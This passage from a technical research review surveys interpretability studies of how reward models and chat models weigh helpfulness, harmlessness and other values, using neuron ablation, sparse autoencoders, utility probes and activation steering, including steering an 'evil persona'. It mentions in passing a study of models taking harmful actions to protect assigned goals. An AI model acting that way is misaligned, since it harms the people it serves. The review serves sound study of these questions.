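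These figures make the loss sound heavier than it is, because retention adds little to plain accuracy here. When two specialists prefer opposite responses, one of them is always right, so retention's denominator includes nearly the whole test and retention is close to the mixed model's accuracy. The mixed models average 50% accuracy on helpfulness tasks and 61% on harmlessness tasks. The helpful specialists are only about one point more accurate on helpfulness tasks. The harmless specialists are ten points more accurate on harmlessness tasks, but most of those tasks reward refusing.

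Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons gives clearer evidence that training on both parts lowers accuracy. The smallest SmolLM2 model gets 64% when trained on both, while versions trained on only one part get 70% and 71% on their own parts. With the largest SmolLM2 model, the mixed version is within 1.4 points of both single-part versions. The Anthropic paper also found that the loss shrinks as models grow, over a much wider range of sizes. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight in training lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The paper suggests that a preference model may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models do this better. That would be context-dependent switching, like Stockfish's choice of sub-network.

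### Removing the most active neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons behind each objective. A neuron here is one of the intermediate activations in an MLP. They scored neuron j in layer l by its average activation over a dataset D,

$$s_j^l(D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[a_j^l(x)\big],$$

using the helpful model on helpful data and the harmless model on harmless data. They took the top 10% in each case and ablated them by setting them to zero.

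Removing harmlessness neurons from the harmless models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and raised it by about 1 point on helpfulness tasks. Removing helpfulness neurons from the helpful models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it by about 5 points on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons promotes its own objective and often suppresses the other.

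A simpler explanation for the gains is that ablation made the models' preferences more random, which would lower accuracy where it was above chance and raise it where it was below. Accuracy followed this pattern in nearly every task. The harmless models fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on requests they should refuse and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on requests they should answer. Scores also moved closer to zero after ablation, which fits a general loss of signal. To show suppression, an ablation would have to push accuracy past chance. This happened in the harmless version of GPT-2 Medium, which went from 6% to 71% on requests it should answer, but the other five architectures stayed below 50%.

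The averages also don't show the large differences between models. Ablation lowered the score of the harmless version of the largest SmolLM2 model by 24 points on harmlessness tasks, while GPT-2 Large's score hardly changed.

### Neurons that serve both objectives

The study's central finding is that the two sets of neurons overlap by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer would overlap by 30%. According to the paper, the shared neurons make up less than 5% of all neurons. This is inconsistent with the 50% figure, because two sets that each contain 10% of the neurons and overlap by 50% share 6.7% of them. If the share is below 5%, the overlap is at most 33%.

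In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons specific to one objective never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. The shared group may be up to twice as large as either objective-specific group, so part of this difference could be due to size.

Shared neurons could help both objectives, for example by detecting that a response is on topic. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this by patching activations from each specialist into the mixed model. A task scores +1 if both patches change accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they change it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither has an effect.

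| Patched neurons | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, as a control for shared | +0.375 | +0.088 |
| Specific to one objective | +0.375 | +0.029 |
| Random, as a control for specific | 0.000 | +0.019 |

On harmlessness tasks, a score of −0.5 means the two patches pushed in opposite directions about three times as often as in the same direction. On helpfulness tasks, the split was almost even, so the evidence for a conflict comes almost entirely from the eight harmlessness tasks. The measure records only the direction of a change, so a shift of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 20.

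### Whether sharing causes the conflict

Tanwar and Atanasova argue that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict because they compete for the same neurons. The patching result doesn't establish this. The two specialists have nearly opposite preferences, so copying any activations that strongly affect the score should make the mixed model behave more like the specialist they came from. Most of the selected neurons are also in late layers, where they may carry a nearly finished score. If so, they would reflect a disagreement between the models that could originate in earlier layers.

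The neurons were chosen by their average activation, which adds to this doubt because a neuron can be highly active on average without distinguishing good responses from bad ones. The appendix reports only tiny differences in activation between preferred and rejected responses. Setting these neurons to zero did more damage than zeroing neurons chosen at random or by how much training had changed them, but that may be because zeroing a very active neuron is a very large intervention.

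Replacing activations with their averages is a gentler method than zeroing them. Tanwar and Atanasova rejected it because the results varied too much, but those results are still informative. In five of the six architectures, the harmless models scored between 68% and 79% on their own held-out data after mean ablation, compared with 70% to 74% before ablation and 52% to 68% when the same neurons were zeroed. Much of the damage from zeroing in these models may therefore come from removing a constant background level that later layers depend on. However, four of the six helpful models fell below 50% under mean ablation, so the two methods differ on which neurons matter.

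Two objectives can also share neurons without sharing a representation. Suppose a network represents helpfulness as the sum of two neurons' activations and harmlessness as their difference. Both objectives use both neurons, yet either quantity can change without affecting the other. Two recent results weaken this objection by making single neurons a more reasonable place to look, though neither concerns reward models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that over half of the active transcoder features in late layers closely match single neurons.

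Larger chat models give better support for the claim. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. They selected neurons by how much their activations changed during safety training, and trained the models by rescaling activations so that each neuron would keep its meaning. This is less certain in Tanwar and Atanasova's models, because they retrained all parameters. In all three chat models, copying the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from a helpful version into a harmless one made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The finding doesn't depend on small models or on selecting neurons by activation size, although copying activations between models with opposed training has the same ambiguity as before.

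The conflict may also originate in the labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that the reward model receives no information about which objective a rater was applying. Suppose that an answer beats a refusal in 90% of comparisons judged for helpfulness but only 20% of those judged for harmlessness. Taken separately, these percentages imply score differences of +2.2 and −1.4. If the data contains equal numbers of both, the answer wins 55% of the time and the difference shrinks to +0.2. The model can't avoid this however its neurons are arranged, because the formula allows only one score per response. This shrinkage may explain why the mixed models' scores lie closer to zero than the specialists', even when the mixed models pick the right response.

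In HH-RLHF, however, the prompt usually reveals which objective applies, since the harmlessness part consists of attempts to provoke the model. A capable enough model could recognise the type of request and satisfy both sets of raters, which would explain why larger models lose less. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a range of possible scores. The range widens where the two objectives conflict, so its width is a built-in conflict signal, much like the one in Stockfish.

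### Tracing the score to features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for considerations without assuming that each has its own neurons. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build one into the reward model itself. Their design, SARM, takes a Llama 3 model, discards the layers above the middle, and passes the last token's activations through a pretrained autoencoder. The score is

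$$r=\sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its learned weight. This has the same form as Shannon's evaluation function, except that training supplies both the terms and the coefficients.

| What the feature responds to, according to GPT-4o | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| Derogatory or offensive content | −8.28 |
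| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |

If a response activates the first feature at 3 and the last at 2 (invented values), they contribute +24.0 and −17.5 in the table's units, so technical content outweighs harm by 6.5. One unit of harmful advice therefore cancels about 1.1 units of calculation. It is less clear what a unit means, because the feature labels are imprecise. The "ethical considerations" feature is also active on a routine offer to answer further questions, and the "derogatory" feature is active on a mild joke about sausages.

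Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety by a constant. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. Changing a feature's weight wᵢ must affect the score whenever that feature is active, so this result shows that the safety feature was active mainly on the intended responses. The largest version of the model also scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3, so making the weights visible did not make the model worse at judging responses.

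Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead apply an autoencoder to ordinary reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. For each of 16,384 features, they compare the total activation on preferred responses, h⁺, with that on rejected ones, h⁻:

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}.$$

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores and considered 32 of them clearly related to safety. This method selects features whose activation differs between good and bad responses, which selecting by average activation does not do. The sign of a score can still be hard to interpret. The top feature scores +0.59, so it is more active in preferred responses, yet GPT-4o describes it as capturing harmful or discriminatory content. It may respond to any discussion of such content, including a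 refusal that explains the problem.

Shi and colleagues tested the features by using them to choose a small share of the training comparisons, altering their labels, and training new reward models. Safety accuracy fell by about 20 points, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed near 90%. Removing the comparisons the features marked as least useful for safety raised safety accuracy by up to 2 points. The features therefore identify data that matters for safety. But because the experiment changed the training data rather than the activations, it doesn't show that the original model used these features to compute its score.

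Safety and chat quality were largely separable in this experiment, which seems to contradict the finding of shared neurons. Both results could hold if the considerations have separate directions across the same neurons, or if ordinary chat rarely brings them into conflict. Training an autoencoder on one of Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models would help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could select features that separate good from bad responses in each part of HH-RLHF, then change the helpfulness features on prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness favor different responses. If the preferred response changed while the harmlessness features kept their values and their effect on the score, the model would be combining two separate considerations, even if they shared many neurons.

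## Reading a language model's overall preference between tasks

Unlike a reward model, a chat model does not output a score. When it has to choose between two tasks, it starts on one of them. Researchers therefore use many such choices to estimate how much it favours each task, then look inside the network for a quantity like the number a chess network's value head outputs.

### Utilities from choices

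Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did the first part for 23 language models. They took 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug, and asked each model which of two it preferred. They put each question 20 times, ten in each order, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then gave every outcome a *utility*, with a mean μ and a spread σ, chosen so that

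$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

came as close as possible to the observed choice rates. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations, so the formula works much like Bradley–Terry with a slightly different curve.

Suppose the denominator is 1 and a model picks a maths problem over a story in 17 of 20 trials, or 85%. This requires a gap of 1.04 between their utilities. If the model picks the story over formatting a table in 14 of 20 trials, the gap between those two is 0.52. Setting the table's utility to 0 gives the story 0.52 and the maths problem 1.56. The fit then predicts that the model will pick the maths problem over the table 94% of the time. If it instead picked the table more often than the maths problem, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of utilities could fit them.

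Preference cycles made up less than 1% of the cases checked in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers correctly predicted 92.0% of the choices left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers.

A gap in utility measures how reliably a model chooses one option over another, not how much better the chosen option is. A model might take $1,001 over $1,000 every time. Exchange rates calculated from utilities may therefore be misleading. For example, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country, and estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes the related point that a consistent ordering of options does not establish coherent dollar values for them.

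The utilities also do not necessarily describe what motivates a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text was judged the best. Judges preferred the text written for a high-utility outcome over the one for a low-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

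### Predicting utility from activations

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used choices with slightly more at stake, since the model had to carry out the task it picked. Their 6,000 tasks included real user queries, competition maths, harmful requests and requests that involved conflicting values. They fitted a utility to each task for two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

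They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. A linear probe learned to predict the utilities from these activations, using 5,000 tasks for training and 1,000 for testing. To test it on unfamiliar topics, the researchers repeatedly left one of 14 topics out of the training data. These are the correlations between predicted and fitted utilities:

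| Model | Held-out tasks | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Squaring the first column gives an r² of about 0.75 for Gemma and 0.89 for Qwen. One objection to an earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, was that the probe might only detect which text the model was about to continue with. The probe can't be detecting which of two tasks the model is about to start, because it is only ever given one.

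### Evaluative and descriptive representations

A probe can predict a model's preferences without finding anything that represents them. If a model prefers maths problems, a probe that detects maths problems will predict its choices well. Gilg and colleagues call a representation *descriptive* if it records what something is like, and *evaluative* if it encodes how favourable the thing is to the model and helps determine its choices. For example, a model could represent ice cream as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative). They expect an evaluative representation to affect choices, to change when preferences change, and to mean the same thing for very different objects.

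Their baseline for description is a probe trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarises the content of a text as a list of numbers. The probes on Gemma and Qwen beat this baseline, by a wider margin on unseen topics. But the baseline's performance depends on the size of the encoder. The tiny encoder used in the earlier report reached a correlation of only 0.35 on unseen topics, while a much larger one, suggested by a reader, came close to a probe on Gemma before chat training. Bianco and Shiller (2026) give a similar warning in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*. They could separate pain from pleasure perfectly in a model's first layers, but a baseline that used only the words kept much of the signal.

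Changing the preference while keeping the task fixed is a stronger test. The earlier report used prompts such as "You hate cheese" for eight subjects. On tasks about those subjects, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often Gemma chose the task. Another test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence, which expressed either interest in a subject or dislike of it. Among 50 tasks, the probe's score rose most for the matching task in 36 of 40 comparisons. Both versions mention the subject, so a match between the task and the prompt can't by itself explain the result.

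The probe also gives higher scores to true statements than to false ones, although it was trained only on tasks. Gilg and colleagues count this as evidence that the scores have a consistent meaning, but it also makes that meaning less specific. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found an axis in Qwen2.5-14B that tracks both what the model calls good and what it accepts as true. They derived the axis by asking the model to support or oppose statements, so it may represent agreement more than value. A direction that separates preferred tasks from others could also partly represent agreement.

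### The evil persona

Chat models can play characters, or *personas*, whose preferences differ from the default assistant's. Gilg and colleagues wrote a prompt for an evil persona that enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive tasks. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a response that fulfilled each request, and applied the probe at the end of the response. The table shows the probe's average score for harmful requests minus its average for harmless ones.

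| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The encoder processes the same conversation, including the persona prompt, but still rates the harmless requests higher. Such prompts can affect its ratings, since an instruction to lie reverses how it rates true and false statements. The sign flip in Gemma is therefore good evidence that the probe detects more than the content of the text. But the flip occurs only at the end of Gemma's response. At the end of the request, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap narrows without changing sign.

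The probe trained on the default assistant also predicts what other personas prefer. For the evil persona, its predictions correlate with the persona's utilities at +0.243, while the assistant's own utilities correlate with them at −0.146, so the probe must detect something besides the assistant's preferences. Still, the probe's correlation is weak (r² = 0.06), and the corresponding figure was −0.16 in the earlier report, which tested a similar persona with a different setup.

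Across 42 pairings of seven personas, a probe trained on one persona always predicted the other persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did. But the probes remained strongly biased toward the persona they were trained on. In pairings without the assistant, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with that persona's preferences and 0.43 with those of the persona they were applied to. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic instead of using a prompt, probes hardly transferred at all, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. Probes did transfer to versions of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to have different characters. The evidence for a shared representation therefore comes mostly, but not only, from personas created by prompts.

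Another reading of these results is that the probe's direction, which Gilg and colleagues call the *preference vector*, represents compliance with the persona prompt. A model that follows an instruction to love cruelty will favour harmful requests, whatever it would otherwise prefer. Steering results fit this reading too. Adding the vector makes the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but doesn't make the default assistant evil.

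The vector also affects refusals, so Gilg and colleagues repeated the steering on questions about the model itself, which gave it nothing to refuse. A judge's rating of the evil persona's evilness still rose from 3.14 to 4.9. They conclude that the vector amplifies the active persona rather than merely making the model more obliging. However, closer compliance with the persona prompt would have the same effect. The default assistant is better evidence against this explanation, because it has no persona prompt to comply with, yet the vector predicts its choices and can change them even between two harmless tasks. The vector could still represent willingness to do a task, which is hard to distinguish from preference when the only measure is which task the model does.

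### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the vector to the activations for one, and subtracted it from those for the other. At layer 23, increasing the vector's strength from −6% to +6% of the activations' average length raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. A random direction had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after looking at the results, and 38 of the 150 test pairs shared a task with the pairs used to choose the layer, so the exact range is less certain than the effect.

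Steering works only from about layer 17 to layer 26, whereas the probe predicts utilities best at around layer 32. This may explain why steering in the earlier report, which used a probe from layer 31, shifted choices by only about 17%, even though it tested pairs where Gemma had no firm preference.

Steering with the preference vector changes how strongly Gemma favours a task without changing what the task is. The maze experiments didn't achieve this, since editing the cheese-tracking channels changed where the mouse went but not how much it valued cheese. When both tasks are harmless and only one is steered, subtracting the vector makes Gemma avoid that task, but adding it makes Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma already rates most harmless tasks near the top of the scale.

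Gemma seems to have stored its choice by the end of the prompt. The researchers copied the activations at that point from a prompt with the tasks in one order into a prompt with the opposite order. This changed which task Gemma picked in about 84% of cases. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the figure fell to about 31%. The stored choice therefore contains some information about whether the preferred task was listed first or second, and more about the task itself.

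None of this steering worked in Qwen. The probe at the layer tested reached a correlation of 0.95, slightly higher than Gemma's, but steering moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't help. The test covered only ten pairs of tasks, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, also found large differences between models. They had a model write about two meaningless "zones", then reran the same text, adding a vector for positive or negative feelings only while the model processed the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking the model to choose between the zones. Five of seven models favoured the steered zone more when the vector had been more positive. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two without a robust effect, so a result from one method of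 steering may not carry over to another, even in the same model. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, which suggests that the models attached the value to the zone rather than to their own state.

### Tasks with conflicting values

Gilg and colleagues test trade-offs most directly in an experiment that sets a task's subject against its type. In the simpler version, the prompt says "You hate cheese" and the task is a maths problem about cheese. Gemma normally prefers maths problems, so the prompt gives it a reason against a task it would otherwise favour. Across eight subjects, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 with the change in Gemma's choices.

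The other version uses pairs of opposing prompts. One prompt describes a passion for cheese and boredom with maths, and the other describes a love of maths and boredom with cheese. Suppose the prompted attitude to a task's subject (cheese) is worth 1 point and the attitude to its type (maths) is worth 2, both invented values. The preference for a maths problem about cheese then changes by +1 − 2 = −1 under the first prompt and by −1 + 2 = +1 under the second. A probe that responds only to the subject would get both signs wrong. A probe that responds only to the prompt's tone would give the same reading under both prompts, because each contains one like and one dislike.

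The researchers combined subjects and types in 24 ways, which gave 48 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.88. They also fitted new utilities under each prompt. The original utilities still predicted these fairly well, because a single sentence doesn't remove Gemma's preference for maths, but the probe predicted them better.

So the probe's score largely follows the net result when two preferences conflict, but the correlation of 0.88 may overstate how closely. That correlation covers every task whose subject *or* type appears in the prompt, so it can include a maths problem about something other than cheese, where only one of the two preferences applies. Such tasks are easier to score and could account for much of the correlation. A separate figure for tasks where both preferences apply would show how closely the score follows the net result when they conflict.

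### What one direction cannot separate

Even a perfect score on those tasks would not show how Gemma combines the two preferences. Suppose that it never computes an overall value, but represents the appeal of the subject, s, and the appeal of the type, t, along two perpendicular directions of length 1:

$$\mathbf{h}=s\,\mathbf{e}_1+t\,\mathbf{e}_2.$$

If the network's choices depend on s + t, a probe trained on utilities will find **w** = **e**₁ + **e**₂, because **w**ᵀ**h** = s + t. This probe predicts every choice and tracks every prompted change in preference. Adding c**w** to the activations raises both s and t by c, so steering also works. A network that merged both considerations into a common scale would give the same results. The probe was trained on one number per task, so it can output only one number, whether or not the network computes it.

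Like Shannon's formula, the probe doesn't detect the conflict. A task with s = +2 and t = −2 scores 0, and so does a task where both are 0. The two tasks differ in s − t, which lies in a direction perpendicular to **w**.

Gilg and colleagues don't claim that their direction is unique. When they removed it from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe predicted utilities nearly as well on familiar topics but much worse on unseen ones. Across a range of other personas, the new probe's direction had a median correlation of 0.55 with the persona's utilities, against 0.58 for the original. Removing the original direction while Gemma was choosing left its choice unchanged in 98–99% of pairs, so steering along that direction can change a choice that Gemma can make without it. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices, which suggests that this control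 disrupts the network in ways unrelated to preference.

Behavioural data shows that preferences between tasks have separable parts. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. They estimated how much each of 15 question features affects the choice when the others are held fixed, much as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero's value output. On the Elo scale, the chance of a very helpful answer adds 204 points, a high risk of harm subtracts 120, and an honest answer that the asker would not want to hear subtracts 310. A question with both the first and last features gets −106, so models should choose an otherwise similar question with neither feature about 65% of the time. The weights are approximate because the models labelled the features themselves and often disagreed.

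A dull question with no conflict could also score −106, and training a probe only on overall utilities provides no signal for distinguishing the two cases. Separating them requires labels for the individual considerations, and work on directions for pairs of named values starts with such labels.

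## Reading and steering conflicts between named values in language models

Chess researchers could use Stockfish to get a king-safety score for every position, but there is no equivalent engine for scoring honesty. To find out how a language model weighs honesty against helpfulness, researchers have to write their own scenarios in which the two conflict, then judge which value each reply favored.

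### Labelling without an engine

Conflict prompts serve the same purpose as the conflict sets in chess. For example, a prompt might request a phishing email and appeal to fairness as justification. As with task preferences, though, a probe might succeed just by detecting the topic. One remedy is to vary the priority while keeping the topic fixed, by sending the same request once with an instruction to rank harmlessness above helpfulness and once with the order reversed.

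Most studies pass each reply to a second language model, the *judge*, which rates how well the reply upholds a value. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges with three human raters. All the correlations lay between 0.74 and 0.80, so the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But at a correlation of 0.77, two raters' scores share only about 60% of their variation, so some of a probe's apparent error will be disagreement about the label.

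Another option is to choose conflicts that a simple program can score. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. The developer's system prompt gives one instruction and the user gives the other. Even simple scoring programs can make mistakes. The one for present tense mainly counted past-tense verbs, so it accepted a reply in the future tense. Nobody has a comparable program for scoring honesty or fairness.

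### Trade-offs measured from behaviour

Some studies estimate weights from replies alone. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a formula that psychologists had fitted to people's polite remarks. Someone has baked a cake, and the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The formula gives each remark u a utility and a probability:

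$$U(u)=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u),\qquad P(u)\propto e^{\alpha U(u)}.$$

U_inf is the log of the probability that the baker infers the true rating. U_soc is the average rating the baker would infer, so it rewards kindness. U_pre rewards remarks that make the speaker seem to strike a certain balance, φ, where 1 means purely informative and 0 means purely kind. α sets how reliably the speaker picks the remark with the highest utility.

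Suppose the cake deserves one star and the speaker must choose between a blunt remark, with a U_inf of −0.2 and a U_soc of 1.2, and "not amazing", with −1.0 and 2.4. This example uses invented values, omits U_pre and sets α to 4. With equal weights of 0.5, the utilities are 0.5 and 0.7, so the speaker says "not amazing" 69% of the time. Raising the informational weight to 0.8 and lowering the social one to 0.2 cuts this to 17%. Fitting the formula means estimating the weights from such frequencies.

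Murthy and colleagues found that letting commercial models reason briefly before answering raised φ by about 0.23. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' value weights much more than people's. In two small open models, these weights changed most during the first quarter of preference training, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of preference data.

These weights are exchange rates, like those fitted to AlphaZero's value output. They describe choices under an assumed formula, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's goals, which come from studies of people, may not be the ones that best describe a language model.

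The weights also depend on the form of the question. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on CFProbe, a set of 1,440 questions they built around twelve conflicts from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges values in a circle with opposed ones on opposite sides. All ten models gave tradition and benevolence higher priority in concrete conflicts than on a standard questionnaire, while nine gave power and conformity lower priority. Demanding an immediate, binding choice raised the priority of security and lowered that of hedonism in all ten.

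Assigning the model a role shifted its priorities in the expected direction for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. This is weak evidence of how much weight a model normally gives each value, because a model told to argue as a security official should favour security whatever its usual priorities. According to *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), which reviews this literature, priorities also shift between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. A model may therefore have no single behavioural weight for honesty. Zhang and colleagues describe their account as strictly behavioural.

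### Fitting a priority margin

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, look for the outcome of value conflicts in a model's activations. A constitution here is a document that sets out which values a model should put first. The study covers ten values, two of which, helpfulness and autonomy, favour giving users what they want. The other eight are mostly protective: harmlessness, honesty, privacy, fairness, wellbeing, transparency, non-manipulation and compliance. They combined these ten values into sixteen conflict pairs and tested five models: Qwen2.5 in three sizes, Mistral 7B and Phi-4. A judge gave each reply a signed score, positive if it favoured the first value of the pair and negative if it favoured the second.

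The fitting has three steps. First, for each pair of values i and j, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights predicts the judge's score from the activations, which gives a direction **d**ᵢⱼ. Second, Che and Wu find the axis **u** that the directions for different pairs have most in common. Third, they give each value a *loading* a, chosen so that aᵢ − aⱼ comes as close as possible to how far **d**ᵢⱼ points along **u**. The *potential* of value i is its loading times the reading on the axis, and the *priority margin* is the difference between two potentials:

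$$m_{ij}(\mathbf{h})=a_i\,\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{h}-a_j\,\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{h}=(a_i-a_j)\,\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{h}.$$

A positive margin predicts that the reply will preserve value i, and a negative margin predicts that it will preserve value j. A calibration step then turns the margin into a probability.

Because each value has its own loading, the method can compose a direction for a pair it has never seen. Suppose four pairs have these invented gaps:

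| Pair | Gap between loadings |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness − helpfulness | 0.40 |
| Honesty − helpfulness | 0.30 |
| Honesty − wellbeing | 0.10 |
| Wellbeing − autonomy | 0.35 |

Only differences matter, so we can set helpfulness to 0. Harmlessness is then 0.40, honesty 0.30, wellbeing 0.20 and autonomy −0.15. The unseen pair of harmlessness and autonomy has a gap of 0.40 − (−0.15) = 0.55, so its composed direction is 0.55**u**. If the reading **u**ᵀ**h** is 2, the margin is 1.1 and the method predicts a reply that puts harmlessness first. A reading of −1 gives a margin of −0.55, which predicts a reply that respects the user's autonomy.

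### Predicting which value wins

To test composition, Che and Wu withheld every label for one pair of values and built its direction from the other pairs. The mean AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across models. They calculated it separately for each priority order in the instructions, so a readout could not score well just by detecting which value the prompt ranked first.

This is a real transfer to new conflicts, but the exact loadings matter less than the formula suggests. AUROC depends only on how a readout ranks the replies, and multiplying every reading by 0.55 or by 0.05 leaves the ranking unchanged. Once the axis and the layer are fixed, composition therefore determines only the sign, meaning which end of the axis favours which value. For honesty against privacy in Qwen2.5-14B, the gap was only 0.007, yet the AUROC was 0.93 and would have been 0.07 with the opposite sign.

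The withheld-pair results also use activations averaged over the whole reply, which includes text that already shows which value won. Che and Wu separately tested prediction before the model generates any text, this time using labels from the target pair. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that had only the text. This test pools both orders of priority, so its numbers are not comparable with the 0.69 to 0.81. In a similar analysis of five pairs, a baseline that used only the order of priority in the instruction reached 0.70 to 0.78.

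The text classifier is also a weak baseline, since it only counts words and word pairs. A large text encoder, like the one tested on Gemma's task preferences, might narrow the gap. Given the full reply, the simple classifier scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the five pairs, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for the activations.

When the system prompt and the user made conflicting demands about format, Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict which would win from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the prompt, with a balanced accuracy of 97%. They labeled the outcomes using fixed checks instead of a judge. A baseline classifier given only which conflict it was, how each side had worded its demand and who had asked for what already reached 80%. The 17-point gap is good evidence that the activations carry information about the outcome beyond those facts.

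### Steering with a composed direction

Che and Wu then steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 12. They set the activations' component along a direction to plus or minus 30% of the typical activation length, instead of adding a vector. The *swing* is the judge's average score at the positive setting minus its average at the negative one.

| Direction | Mean swing (judge points) |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the pair itself | 59.0 |
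| Composed from other pairs | 42.8 |
| Random | 3.2 |

A composed direction thus has almost three quarters of the effect of one fitted to the pair. Transparency and compliance each occur in only one pair, so withholding that pair makes it impossible to compute their loadings or compose a direction from them.

The size of the effect varies a lot from pair to pair. In a larger experiment with fitted directions, the swing was 85.7 points for privacy against autonomy but only 14.9 for honesty against wellbeing. In another comparison across ten pairs, steering along the shared axis produced a mean swing of 52.1 points, compared with 50.4 for each pair's own direction, so tailoring the direction to each pair added nothing on average. Over half of the replies in the larger experiment stopped at a 300-token limit, so the judge often scored unfinished answers.

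As with Qwen's task preferences, a direction can predict the outcome well but steer the model poorly. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama towards the system's instruction, the average of four separately fitted directions raised compliance from 13% to 53%, while the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%.

### What the shared axis separates

Helpfulness and autonomy lie towards one end of the axis and the protective values towards the other, partly because of how the pairs were chosen. Nine of the first ten pairs (all except honesty against wellbeing) set helpfulness or autonomy against a protective value, so an axis fitted to these pairs will mostly capture that contrast, whatever else the model represents.

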